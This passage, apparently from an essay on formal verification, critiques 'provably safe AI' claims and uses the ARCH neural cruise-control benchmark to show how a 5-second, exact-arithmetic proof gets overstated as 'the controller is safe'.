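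Similar wording appears in proposals for making advanced AI safe. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT describes the goal as harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics". He argues that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. The proofs for neural controllers fall far short of this standard because they apply only to a set of equations, often over just a few seconds.

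In a talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) proposes using AI to write programs together with proofs that they are correct. He reports success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean. The horizon is less of an obstacle for such programs, because a loop invariant can cover any number of repetitions and there may be no plant whose reachable states have to be enclosed. But if the program controls a physical machine, a proof about the code alone doesn't show that the machine is safe.

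Some research agendas word the claim more carefully than others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions" and adds that current methods can't give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also notes that worst-case guarantees require assumptions about the environment.

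*AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and describes guarantees that certain security properties hold "under all possible conditions". A proof covers only the conditions its model can represent, and the racing car crashed under conditions outside its model. But the passage is mainly about software and infrastructure, and it is immediately followed by the caveat that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks.

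Critics have focused on the model of the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that many papers "substantially over-claim", though he supports formal verification as one method among several. He discusses "guaranteed safe AI", a framework in which a verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification according to a world model. He objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The racing car example supports his objection.

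He also argues that a proof's conclusions become "completely irrelevant" if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This may be fair for models with billions of parameters, but it is too strong for small controllers, where an error term in the model can cover the rounding.

Hatfield-Dodds doesn't mention time limits, but one could go unnoticed in the framework. If the specification is "no crash within 7 s", the verifier can correctly certify the car as safe by that standard. Someone who hears only "guaranteed safe" won't know that the guarantee covers just 7 s.

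In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that today's drones come without proofs that they cannot crash. He argues that such proofs would be so valuable that we should expect to know of several examples if they were remotely practical. The quadrotor proofs in the ARCH competition are consistent with his argument, since they cover 5 s in a model without obstacles or wind. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the framework, calls Dickson's article and Hatfield-Dodds's talk the two most substantive critiques.

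### One result, written twice

The cruise control benchmark from the ARCH competition shows how much a short claim can leave out. All four tools verified it, so a brief summary might be:

> The cruise controller is safe.

With its conditions, the result for the three tools that model sampled control is:

Two cars drive along a straight road. The car in front is 79 to 100 m ahead and drives at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The car behind, which is controlled by a neural network, drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and neither car is accelerating. The car in front then receives a constant braking command of −2 m/s². According to the benchmark's equations of motion, the controlled car stays at least 10 m plus 1.4 s times its own speed behind the car in front throughout the next 5 s. This assumes that the network receives exact measurements every 0.1 s, that its output stays constant in between, that the car's computer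 evaluates the network without rounding errors, and that the verification tool works correctly.

Immrax's result needs a different last sentence, because the network acts continuously in its model. A dReach version would also have to specify the state box, which isn't necessary for the other tools because they enclose all reachable states.

The full version also lets readers ask what happens after the 5 s. We calculate from the benchmark's equations that the car in front is still moving at about 23 m/s at that point and would need another 11 s to stop, so the proof covers less than a third of the braking manoeuvre.

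Deleting "5 s" from the statement would not make it a sensible claim about unlimited time, because the braking command never ends. The car in front would stop after about 16 s and then drive backwards towards the controlled car. A proof for a whole trip needs a different model, such as the one in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. That model sets a braking car's acceleration to zero once it has stopped, and lets the other car speed up and slow down again within fixed limits.
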